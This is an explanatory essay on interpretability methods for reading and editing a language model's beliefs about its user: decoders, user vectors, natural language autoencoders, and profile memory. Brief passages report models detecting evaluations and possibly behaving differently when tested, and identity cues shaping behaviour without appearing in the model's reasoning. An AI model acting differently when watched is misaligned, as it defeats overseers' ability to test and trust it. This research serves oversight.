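A *decoder* avoids this restriction by answering questions about activations in ordinary language. Transluce built its decoder on a method from *LatentQA*, which trains one language model to answer open-ended questions about another's activations. Choi and colleagues start with a copy of the model they are studying. They feed the copy a row of placeholder tokens, replace the vectors at those positions with the original model's activations, and add a question, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user.

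Training requires activations paired with correct answers, which here are the revealed beliefs. Choi and colleagues listed 80 attributes, including marital status and how often someone exercises. For each value of an attribute, they generated system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) that indicate that value. They also generated user questions whose answers should depend on it. In one example, the system prompt states that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

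Llama-3.1-8B, the model being studied, then answered the question. GPT-4.1-mini read the answer and picked the value that the assistant seemed to have assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. The final dataset of 78,964 examples includes only those where this value matched the intended one and the model leaned towards it more than it did without the system prompt. Without the second condition, the model's default assumptions, such as that people live in the United States, would have been counted as beliefs about a particular user. During training, the decoder received only the activations from the user's question, so it could not copy the attribute from the system prompt.

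Choi and colleagues tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of conversations, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of conversations, more than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders did. The decoder therefore tracks the model's belief about the user's gender more closely than the user's actual gender. This can help users understand why they get certain answers, but 61% accuracy is weak for learning about the users themselves.

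The 73% applies to one attribute in one small model, because revealed beliefs are hard to measure in real conversations. To find out which gender the model assumed, the researchers asked it for a hypothetical Wikipedia summary box and obituary for the user. They kept a conversation only if both gave the same gender. Other requests biased the result. For example, when asked for a story about the user, the model almost always wrote about a woman, whoever the user was. The researchers found no request that worked well for other attributes, or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

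For that larger model, Choi and colleagues could check the decoder only against the users' survey answers. The decoder got 47% of users' genders right, while asking the model got 26% right with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, which would make decoders more valuable even when their accuracy is mediocre.

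For the second test, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder's answer changed, say from "female" to "male", then let the studied model continue from the adjusted activations. The model's behaviour mostly changed to match the new answer when the decoder read every layer, but changed much less when the decoder read a single middle layer. Neither version of the decoder was clearly better at reading attributes, so the first test alone would have given no reason to prefer one.

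Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder on changes to the model made without using the decoder. They found groups of 8 to 26 neurons (individual units inside the model) that pushed the model to assume the user was from France, India or South Korea. When they turned these neurons up, the model's answers shifted towards the corresponding country, and so did the decoder's.

### When the decoder does the guessing

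A decoder that is itself a language model can draw conclusions that the model it decodes never drew. Anthropic raises this problem for its *activation oracles*, which are decoders trained on a wider mix of tasks so that they can answer questions about almost anything in the activations. A model might represent several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could combine them itself and report "Irish" as the model's belief. If a product showed Ines the label "easily discouraged" from such a decoder, the label might be the decoder's own guess and have played no part in her feedback.

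In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, another Transluce team (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits what the decoder receives by placing a simple filter between it and the activations. The filter has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and, for each token, passes on only the 16 most active. It doesn't receive the question, so concepts can't be selected to suit a particular answer. After enough training, the decoder answered questions about gender and age, two attributes missing from its question-answering examples, about as accurately as one given the full activations.

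The filter lets people inspect the concepts behind an answer, although these can be hard to interpret. When the system prompt described the user as a woman, the active concepts included words such as "her" and "girl". For a male user, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These names might lead a decoder to answer "male", but they don't clearly show that the model takes the user for a man.

### Belief Self-Distillation

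Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for one small vector that researchers can both read and change, rather than free-form answers. For a conversation $c$ and a user attribute $a$, they first ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability of each option. They average these probabilities over several wordings and option orders to get a distribution $\mathbf{b}_a(c)$, which they treat as the model's belief.

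Next, they take the activations $\mathbf{h}_T(c)$ at the last token of the conversation, from one layer, and compress them with a matrix $\mathbf{A}$:

$$\mathbf{v}(c) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_T(c).$$

This *user vector* has 128 numbers where the activations had 4,096. A second copy of the same model then gets the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Another matrix, $\mathbf{B}$, writes the user vector into the second copy's activations $\mathbf{h}_S$:

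$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_S = \mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{v}(c).$$

The second copy now produces its own distribution over the options, $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)$. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbf{b}_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they are equal. The second copy can learn about the user only through those 128 numbers, so they have to carry whatever it needs to answer as the first copy did.

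Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices for three models of similar size on about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 were real chats, and the other 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which they added because hostile or deceptive users are rare in ordinary chats. The 13 attributes include the user's gender, income, political orientation, emotional state, intent and trust in AI.

Compressing the full activations into the user vector lost little information about the model's beliefs, since simple probes recovered them almost as well from the vector. The vector also worked better for changing those beliefs. To change a belief about income from middle to low, for example, the researchers computed the average user vector for each group and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with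 21% for the same procedure on the full activations and 13% for a push of equal size in a random direction. The vector's advantage over the full activations was smaller on the other models, with 51% against 38% on Qwen3-8B and 44% against 21% on OLMo-3-7B.

On Llama-3.1-8B, these edits, each aimed at one attribute, also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. This may be partly because the models don't represent all these attributes separately. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a friendly style were nearly the same in all three models. An edit that makes the model treat someone as more sceptical of AI may therefore also make it treat them as more hostile, although many sceptics are polite.

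Holmov and colleagues' 78% also counts only the model's answers to direct multiple-choice questions about the user, so it measures something narrower than a revealed belief. This sort of question worked badly for Choi and colleagues on the 70B model. Wording affected the answers in Holmov and colleagues' test, since on average only 72% to 78% of the individual questions about an attribute gave that attribute's majority answer. For ordinary requests, they give examples in which the edited model changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but no comparable count. They also find that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on what it assumes about the user's intentions.

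The researchers estimate that only about 20% of the user vector is specific to the user. The rest is the same for everyone and describes a default person, whom the models take to be male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-meaning. They are confident only that this person is well-meaning. If a user differs from this default, the model has to pick up cues to that difference to represent them accurately.

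The three models represent differences between users in partly similar ways. Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's user vectors to align with another's, then examined conversations in which the two models had reached different conclusions. In 53% to 54% of these, a probe on the second model decoded the transferred vector as the first model's belief, compared with 30% for a random rotation. A company that changed its model could not simply carry over its users' vectors and expect the new model to treat them the same way.

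### Declared and inferred attributes

A user's profile might state "I don't have much money", or the model might infer low income from a conversation about overdue bills. To test whether the model's activations represent both in the same way, Holmov and colleagues wrote 15,000 prompts that each put a short declaration before a simple task, and trained linear probes to recover the declared attribute.

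The researchers scored the probes with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common categories equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 on other prompts with declarations. When the researchers applied the probes to natural conversations and compared their output with the model's beliefs, the score fell to 0.43, while guessing would score about 0.34. Scores for the other two models dropped similarly.

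The experiment's design probably explains part of the fall. Each value of an attribute had only four phrasings, and the same phrasings appeared in training and testing, with only the task after them changed, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognizing a sentence. Also, more than half of the collection that the "natural" conversations came from consisted of adversarial prompts, which are not typical of how people chat.

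The reverse experiment better shows how much declared and inferred attributes have in common. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the model's inferred beliefs scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on declared attributes. With the other models, they scored 0.58 and 0.65 on declared attributes. A declaration therefore seems to affect much of the representation that a model forms by inference, but a probe trained only on declarations may miss inferred beliefs altogether.

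A probe trained on profiles that contain the words "I am easily discouraged" might miss the same assumption when an assistant infers it from Ines's apologies. Transluce's decoder may have a similar weakness, because the attributes in its training data came from system prompts. The decoder did generalize to real conversations, but Choi and colleagues could compare it with revealed beliefs there only for gender.

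### Turning activations into sentences

Probes, question-answering decoders and user vectors find only what someone thought to look for. *Natural language autoencoders* describe a model's activations in text without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and used them to examine Claude models before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

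An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* takes an activation vector $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The *reconstructor* gets only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\Big],$$

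where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. They work rather like a witness and a sketch artist: if the drawing resembles the suspect, the witness must have passed on enough information. The finished pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires readable text, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and the verbalizer kept that style.

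The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation where the context suggests it. They also revealed a mistaken guess about users that the researchers might not have thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.

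The training data independently supported the explanation. This matters because individual descriptions from the verbalizer often contain false claims about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that further training does not reduce the error rate much. The descriptions are more accurate about themes than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description could identify the subject correctly but name a source that does not appear in the passage. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

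They measured these errors by comparing the descriptions with the text that the model had read, which isn't possible for a claim about what the model assumes. Anyone could check her messages to see whether Ines had apologized twice, but to check whether the model considered her fragile, researchers would have to go back to the two tests and see how the model treats her. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a version of the second test on other subjects. They edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

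Several critics argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, if a witness and a sketch artist have come to use "sailor" to mean a scar on the chin, the drawing will be right even if the suspect has never been to sea. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, because the overall reconstruction can be good even when one of the claims is false.

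There is some evidence for this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. More direct tests are starting to appear. For instance, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages to test whether a description reveals the writer's first language.

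### Looking for a person's values

The attributes in these studies are mostly demographics, moods and intentions, though a few are closer to values. Holmov and colleagues include political orientation, the kind of evidence a user prefers, and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation of what they already think. The last would be useful for Ines, but it describes what she wants from a conversation, and she might reject that wish when she rereads her draft a week later.

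As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a read-out of a particular user's values from a model's activations. The closest papers are *Model vs. User* (2026) and *BACH-V* (2026). *Model vs. User* trains a linear probe to score activations on the ten basic values in a standard psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, such as security and achievement. It tracks these scores through a conversation, but they estimate the values the model encodes as it responds, which may not be the user's. The probes in *BACH-V* detect value concepts in text, so a text about loyalty can activate one whether or not the reader cares about loyalty.

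Other studies probe for preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) predicts which tasks a model itself will choose. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tries to predict which of two replies a person preferred, but a single choice may reveal little about the person's values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) concerns individual users' values, but it supplies them to the model from a profile instead of looking for them in the activations.

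Transluce's method could in principle extend to values. Researchers would need questions whose answers depend on what the user cares about, such as whether to accept a promotion that means moving away from elderly parents. If the model advised one user to take the promotion and another to stay, its advice would reveal an assumption about each user. But chatbots often answer such questions with a balanced list of considerations, and if every user gets the same list, the answers reveal no belief to compare with the read-out. The advice could also differ for reasons unrelated to values, such as an assumption that one user needs the money.

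Researchers can interpret activations better than they could in 2024, and can often tell whether a model represents someone like Ines as a woman, a graduate or a person under stress. They don't yet have a tested way to tell whether it represents her as someone who cares more about writing well than about being encouraged. Even a successful method would recover only the model's inference about her values, including any stereotypes that shaped it.

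## How a stored profile takes effect through activations

Suppose the line in Ines's profile reads "I want blunt criticism of my drafts", and she pastes in the essay whose central argument fails. The line can affect the assistant's comments only after software selects it from storage and places it in the prompt. The model then converts it into activations, combines it with everything else in the prompt, including her apologies, and writes an answer. Along the way, the line can be lost, have less influence than other text, or be interpreted in ways Ines never intended.

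### Selecting the line from storage

According to *BenchPreS* (2026), many systems put the whole memory at the start of the conversation as text. Others search the memory and pass on only what seems relevant. Typically the software turns the user's message and each stored item into vectors, then picks the items whose vectors are closest to the message's. *Evoking User Memory* criticizes the first approach as inefficient and the second because it finds only surface matches. If Ines's essay is about housing policy, the closest items will probably be about housing. Her line about blunt criticism matters more for the answer than anything she once said about rent, but it shares almost no content with the draft, so the search may miss it.

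In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant's memory for preferences of this sort. They simulated four users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and places changed. Each user had preferences on 14 matters, such as how long answers should be and whether the assistant should ask before acting, and some preferences differed between work and private life. Over 99 sessions, the users revealed their preferences by reacting to what the assistant did. The assistant then had to choose the right setting for each preference in new sessions, with access to its memory but not to the old conversations.

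Random choice would have been right 45.2% of the time, and models with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Three memory systems that search for relevant items did no better, at about 50%. A fourth system, which keeps its notes in one file and gives the model the whole file, reached 59.2%. In a sample of what the models had received, Li and colleagues found an applicable preference in 60 of 111 cases with the file, but in only 7 of 334 with search. In one case they traced, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four systems had stored the objection, and one of the searches retrieved the reminder but not the objection.

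Ines typed her line herself, so it should be easier to find than a complaint in the middle of a chat. When Li and colleagues gave the models the right setting and its definition directly, the models chose it 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the user. So most of the wrong choices occurred because the models didn't have the preference in usable form.

### Placing it among other text

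The profile line reaches the model alongside the product's instructions, other entries and the draft. The surrounding text and the line's wording affect what it seems to apply to. In a private conversation, one of the simulated users asked for one task at a time, and the file recorded this as a general rule. At work the same user wanted the assistant to organize several topics at once, but three of the four models chose one at a time in every repetition. Where a user's work and private preferences differed, models with the file got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for models with no memory.

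A similar problem could arise if the software shortened Ines's line to "prefers blunt feedback". Without "of my drafts", the assistant might be blunt about a letter of condolence. More text might not help. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of assistants that draw on long user histories, attributes most failures to poor judgement of the evidence rather than lack of access to it.

### Turning it into activations and an answer

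The model has no separate place for preferences. Its layers process Ines's line in the same way as her essay, and can draw on it heavily, slightly or hardly at all. If $e$ is the line and $x$ is the rest of the prompt, then

$$h = F(e, x), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid h),$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and $y$ for the answer. $F$ is not a sum of one part for $e$ and another for $x$, so the effect of changing the line depends on what surrounds it. The same words could transform the comments on one draft and make no difference to the next.

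The weights also supply the meaning of "blunt". They reflect how many people have used the word, some of whom meant "rude". Ines may just want the worst problem first, but her line doesn't specify that, so the model may write curt sentences and still keep the usual gentle order.

Models can then fall back on habits from training when they write. Li and colleagues found five settings that models often failed to carry out after choosing them correctly, including keeping answers terse, hiding the reasoning and offering few alternatives. An AI judge rated the behaviour as matching the setting in 60% of these cases, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. One model chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Similarly, an assistant could register that Ines wants bluntness and still open with two compliments because it does so for everyone.

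### When the conversation contradicts the user

Ines's apologies conflict with the line in her profile. This sort of conflict is easier to study with identity, because researchers can write conversations in which a user's stated identity plainly differs from the one their interests suggest.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates, over half of them with such a conflict. For example, a simulated user introduces himself as a man, then asks for advice about clothing design and other interests stereotypically associated with women. The conversations cover 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits follow the introduction. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They read the models' activations with linear probes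 and asked the models questions such as "What is my race?" and, less directly, which books represent people from the user's background.

When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained what users had said about themselves, although OLMo's probe accuracy for age fell to 67% by the end. When users had said nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics alone produced an inference. The probe on Gemma labelled 98.8% of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of users with neutral interests.

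Stating an identity weakened these inferences but did not always prevent them. On Gemma, the probes picked the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39% when users said they were white or non-binary, or when their interests were stereotyped as Asian or Hispanic and clashed with their stated race. On Llama, most stereotypes did not override the stated identity. The exception was gender, where the probes gave the wrong group up to 38.6% of the time.

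This showed up much less in the models' answers. When asked directly, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. When asked indirectly, only Gemma named it consistently more often, and only for gender, where the increase was 7.8% to 26.3% of answers. The probes may also overstate the problem or miss part of it, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them on stated identities, and such probes are poor at detecting inferred identities.

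The researchers then steered the models by adding the probe's direction for the stated group to the activations. By the end of the conversation, the models ranked the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the steering was too strong, a model replied with only the group's name. When users had stated no identity, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

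A product could in principle support Ines's line in the same way, by pushing the activations towards "wants blunt criticism" whenever her apologies start to outweigh it. It would need a reliable direction for that preference, and nobody has published one yet. It would also need the line itself, because steering worked only when the user had said which way to steer.

### How cues combine, and how hard they are to switch off

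Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how far cues move a model's activations and whether its answers move with them. They had GPT-4o write pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. In one of each pair, the user's messages contained cues to race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and in the other they contained neutral filler. Both ended with the same request for five films. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other at the last token of the request,

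$$\Delta A = A(\text{cued}) - A(\text{neutral}),$$

and compared the size of this difference with the change in the recommended films. They used 50 pairs for each of nine groups and five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Where the cues changed the film recommendations, larger differences in activations tended to accompany larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a white user changed none of them.

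When two cues were combined, such as one for race and one for gender, a weighted sum of the separate activation differences accounted for about two thirds of the combined difference. But the films changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate changes. So even someone who knew exactly how Ines's line and her apologies each affect the assistant would still have to test them together.

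Yan and colleagues also tried to switch cues off. They averaged the activation differences for an attribute to get a direction $\hat v$, then removed some multiple of it while the model wrote:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\hat v\,(\hat v^\top h).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this deletes the component along $\hat v$, and larger values overshoot. At $\alpha = 5$, removing the direction for race from Qwen3-8B cut the share of films associated with the cued race by 9 to 13 percentage points. On the same model, removing the direction was up to 9.2 times as effective as an instruction to ignore the user's demographics, measured by how far the film descriptions moved. On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way.

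The comparison matters for profiles because a profile entry is the same kind of thing as an instruction in the prompt. Ines could add "Don't go easy on me because I sound nervous", and it might do less than she hopes. Editing activations also has problems. Across 18 settings on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the targeted content fell significantly in only seven, and the other attribute's content stayed the same in only three of those seven. All the removal tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and requests for films.

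Some of these changes may occur simply because the model continues the subject the user raised. For example, a user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families without the model assuming anything about the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from the effect of assumptions about the user.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that the topic strongly affects a model's advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took over 34,000 conversations by people who had reported their own demographics and appended questions about salaries, medical care, benefits, law and politics. Where the suggested salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the furthest groups averaged $342, but the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. Linear probes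 on two of the three models recovered users' demographics poorly, and the topic of a conversation usually predicted the advice best. Talk of job hunting lowered the suggested salary, and talk of luxury travel raised it.

These results suggest that the template experiments are a worst case for demographic stereotyping, since real users rarely mention six stereotyped interests in one chat. They also show an influence that wouldn't appear in a list of the model's beliefs about the user. If Ines discusses job applications for an hour and then asks what fee to request for an essay, the model may suggest a lower fee without having concluded anything about her. Telling the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

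### What a name or a hobby brings with it

Profile entries are also cues, and a true entry can suggest things its owner never wrote. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024. They trained probes for gender, race and class on messages in which artificial users stated these attributes outright, then gave four open models messages that contained only a name or an occupation.

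On Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter French model, the gender probe scored 0.989 on first names, meaning it correctly ranked a typically male and a typically female name 98.9% of the time. The race probe scored 0.984 on surnames that are most common among Black or white Americans. For occupations, the gender reading closely followed the share of women in each US occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

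Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also put sports preferences into the system prompt, as if an assistant had remembered them from earlier chats, and asked for a choice between stereotypically male and female occupations. GPT-5 recommended the male occupation in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men, and in 62.5% when they were associated with women. But when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it refused over 98% of the time and asked for more context. They could not trace the effect inside GPT-5 because its activations are not public.

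A user can easily read a profile entry such as "Plays rugby" and correct it if it is false. If it is true, the user has no reason to change it, and nothing in the profile links it to career advice. Even a profile that lists every stored fact cannot show what the model's weights associate with each one. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives a model three facts about a user and sorts the claims in the model's answer into those the facts state, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes, and fabrications. A user can check only the first kind by reading the profile.

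### One line about who the user is

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in joint work with Transluce, reported on the effects of profiles that contain little more than the user's identity. They studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which puts the user's account e-mail address into the prompt. For each of 280 identities, they supplied an e-mail address and a one-line memory file with a name and an employer or occupation. The line also pointed to a second file with more about the user, which Claude never opened.

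The four groups of 70 identities were well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans. Claude did four tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving very hard questions, graded answers, and handled requests that might be harmful. Each task had about 100 items, which were the same for every identity.

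On average, the well-known AI figures made little difference. Claude was slightly less confident with them than with ordinary users that it would act as it had predicted (by 1.4 percentage points) and that it could solve the hard questions (by 1.5 points), and it gave them grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same directions, so the employer's name had some effect even without a famous person.

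Some individuals produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results describe the model's associations with a name and are not evidence about the people who have that name.

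The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell's identity with four controls. Her name and address led 22 models to show lower confidence and 21 or 22 to give lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answers to be graded. After correction for multiple comparisons, the decreases were significant in 16 models for confidence and in 12 or 13 for grades. No model shifted significantly the other way. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, however, Askell ranked only 45th by size of effect, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first. The associations differ between models, and nobody could have predicted the ranking from the profiles.

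Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable sign that the user's identity is affecting their behaviour. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is an exception among recent models. The effect on behaviour has not declined to match. When Zhong and colleagues turned reasoning off for the dilemmas, most of the effect remained, so reading the reasoning would not have caught it.

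Ines is not famous, so the name in her profile probably evokes few associations. Even celebrities from outside AI barely changed Claude's confidence in the dilemmas. But a line naming her employer could matter, and she would find nothing wrong with it by reading it.

### Is a profile only as trustworthy as the activations?

This supports an objection to relying on profiles. A profile affects answers only through the model's activations, which nobody fully understands, so it can be no more trustworthy than those activations. Ines would therefore be wrong to feel reassured by a tidy page of settings.

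A profile affects what the model writes only through activations, but ordinary software can also read the profile. If Ines's profile says that the assistant must ask before sending mail, a program can hold every message until she approves it, whatever the model has computed. Li and colleagues used this kind of program to carry out the settings that their models chose. It handled permission to act easily enough, but a program can't make criticism blunt. Preferences that take judgement to follow, which include most of a person's values, still act only through activations.

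Nobody fully understands activations, and no researcher can yet follow Ines's line through every layer to the comment it produces. Still, people often have good reason to trust things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they had seen how it affected patients.

The conclusion is wrong because it conflates two kinds of trust in a profile. Ines can trust its *content*, meaning that it correctly records what she said or wants, and its *use*, meaning that the assistant's answers depend on it as they should. Whether "I want blunt criticism of my drafts" is what she wrote doesn't depend on activations. The line would still be accurate if she gave it to a human editor or moved it to another company's assistant, even if a poor model misused it.

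Use does depend on activations, but testing it doesn't require reading them. Suppose a tester picks a version of Ines's line at random, $E$, and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. Let $H$ be the resulting activations and $Y$ the answer. Since the line reaches the answer only through the activations, information theory guarantees that

$$I(E;Y) \le I(E;H),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The answer can't reflect the line any more than the activations do. This may look like the objection in mathematical form, but it also helps the tester. If the answers reliably change with the line, the activations must have carried it, and the tester has learned this from text alone.

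Several of the experiments above worked this way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the effect of remembered sports on GPT-5, and Zhong and colleagues found the effect of a name on Claude, without access to either model's activations. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an outsider can work out what an agent has retained about a user by testing guesses against the agent's visible replies and actions. The paper treats this as a threat to privacy, but an auditor acting for the user could use the same method. Such tests can measure how much an edit changes the answers and how much the answers vary with things the profile leaves out.

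The objection also doesn't support using the rival pointer, the model's internal representation of Ines. That representation consists of activations, so any doubt about activations applies to it directly. Ines can at least read her profile, but checking the representation requires a read-out that may itself be wrong.

### What survives of the objection

Experiments on how a model uses a profile justify trust only for the model and the kinds of situation they cover. A tester who doesn't understand the mechanism, which could be used to predict how the model would treat a new case, has to assume that the new case will resemble the old ones. The results for GLM-5.2 show how risky it is to assume that findings from one model apply to another, and a product can change its model overnight.

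Testers also have to think of the right things to vary. Most safety tests use invented names and companies, and such tests could not have shown that Claude treats a few real people differently. For Ines, the relevant cue might be an apology, the time she writes, or the subject of her essay. A tester who varied only the line about criticism could find that it works well but miss that it stops working after midnight.

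A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters and reported that models can internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. This doesn't show that any model follows profiles more carefully when it detects a test, but behaviour alone may not rule that out. Activations could provide evidence that experiments on text can't.

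They could also help with repairs. If Ines's line has no effect, developers can check the product's logs to see whether the software put it in the prompt. If it did, the model may have given the line little weight, taken "blunt" to mean something else, or started with praise as it usually does. Each fault needs a different fix, but the gentle comments on her draft could look the same in all three cases.

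## Testing and constraining how a model uses a profile

To find out whether Ines's line about blunt criticism works, a tester first has to decide what counts as blunt. Suppose an answer counts if its first sentence names the draft's worst problem. Call that behaviour $B$, her entry $e$, the opposite entry ("I want gentle criticism of my drafts") $e'$, and everything else in the prompt $c$. The *edit effect* is how far the model's behaviour changes in the stated direction when one entry changes and all else stays the same:

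$$\text{edit effect} = P(B \mid e, c) - P(B \mid e', c).$$

The *unlisted influence* is how far behaviour varies with inferences about the user that the profile does not contain, while the profile stays fixed. To measure it, the tester writes a second version of the conversation, $c'$, that differs from $c$ only in the cues to such an inference, such as apologies:

$$\text{unlisted influence} = \big|\,P(B \mid e, c) - P(B \mid e, c')\,\big|.$$

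Both measures use probabilities because software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a blunt answer on one run and a gentle one on the next.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs Ines's prompt 100 times with calm, neutral messages, and 80 of the answers are blunt. With the opposite entry, 30 are blunt, so the edit effect is 50 percentage points. The tester then restores her real entry and rewrites the messages so that she sounds anxious. Now 55 answers are blunt, so the unlisted influence is 25 percentage points.

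With 100 runs per version, chance alone can move these results quite a lot. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

or about 6 points in both comparisons. The true edit effect therefore probably lies between 38 and 62 points, and the true unlisted influence between 12 and 38.

Ines's profile does well on the first test because her entry has a large effect on how blunt the answers are. Her tone also affects bluntness, but the test can't detect the effect of her apologies because the messages were calm in both versions. If she wrote the entry to guard against her habit of seeking reassurance, it works worst when she is doing that.

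A model that gives everyone the same gentle comments also fails, because its edit effect is zero even though it has no unlisted influence. The edit effect may also depend on the conversation, so the tester should try the opposite entry with the anxious messages too. If 25 of the answers to those messages were blunt, the edit effect for them would be only 30 points.

A larger edit effect isn't always better, since Ines doesn't want a blunt response to a letter of condolence. Some unlisted influences are also welcome. For example, if she says the essay is due in ten minutes, she would probably rather hear about a typo in the title than a flaw in the argument. The measures show how much behaviour varies, but someone still has to judge how much it should vary.

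### Entries that apply where they shouldn't

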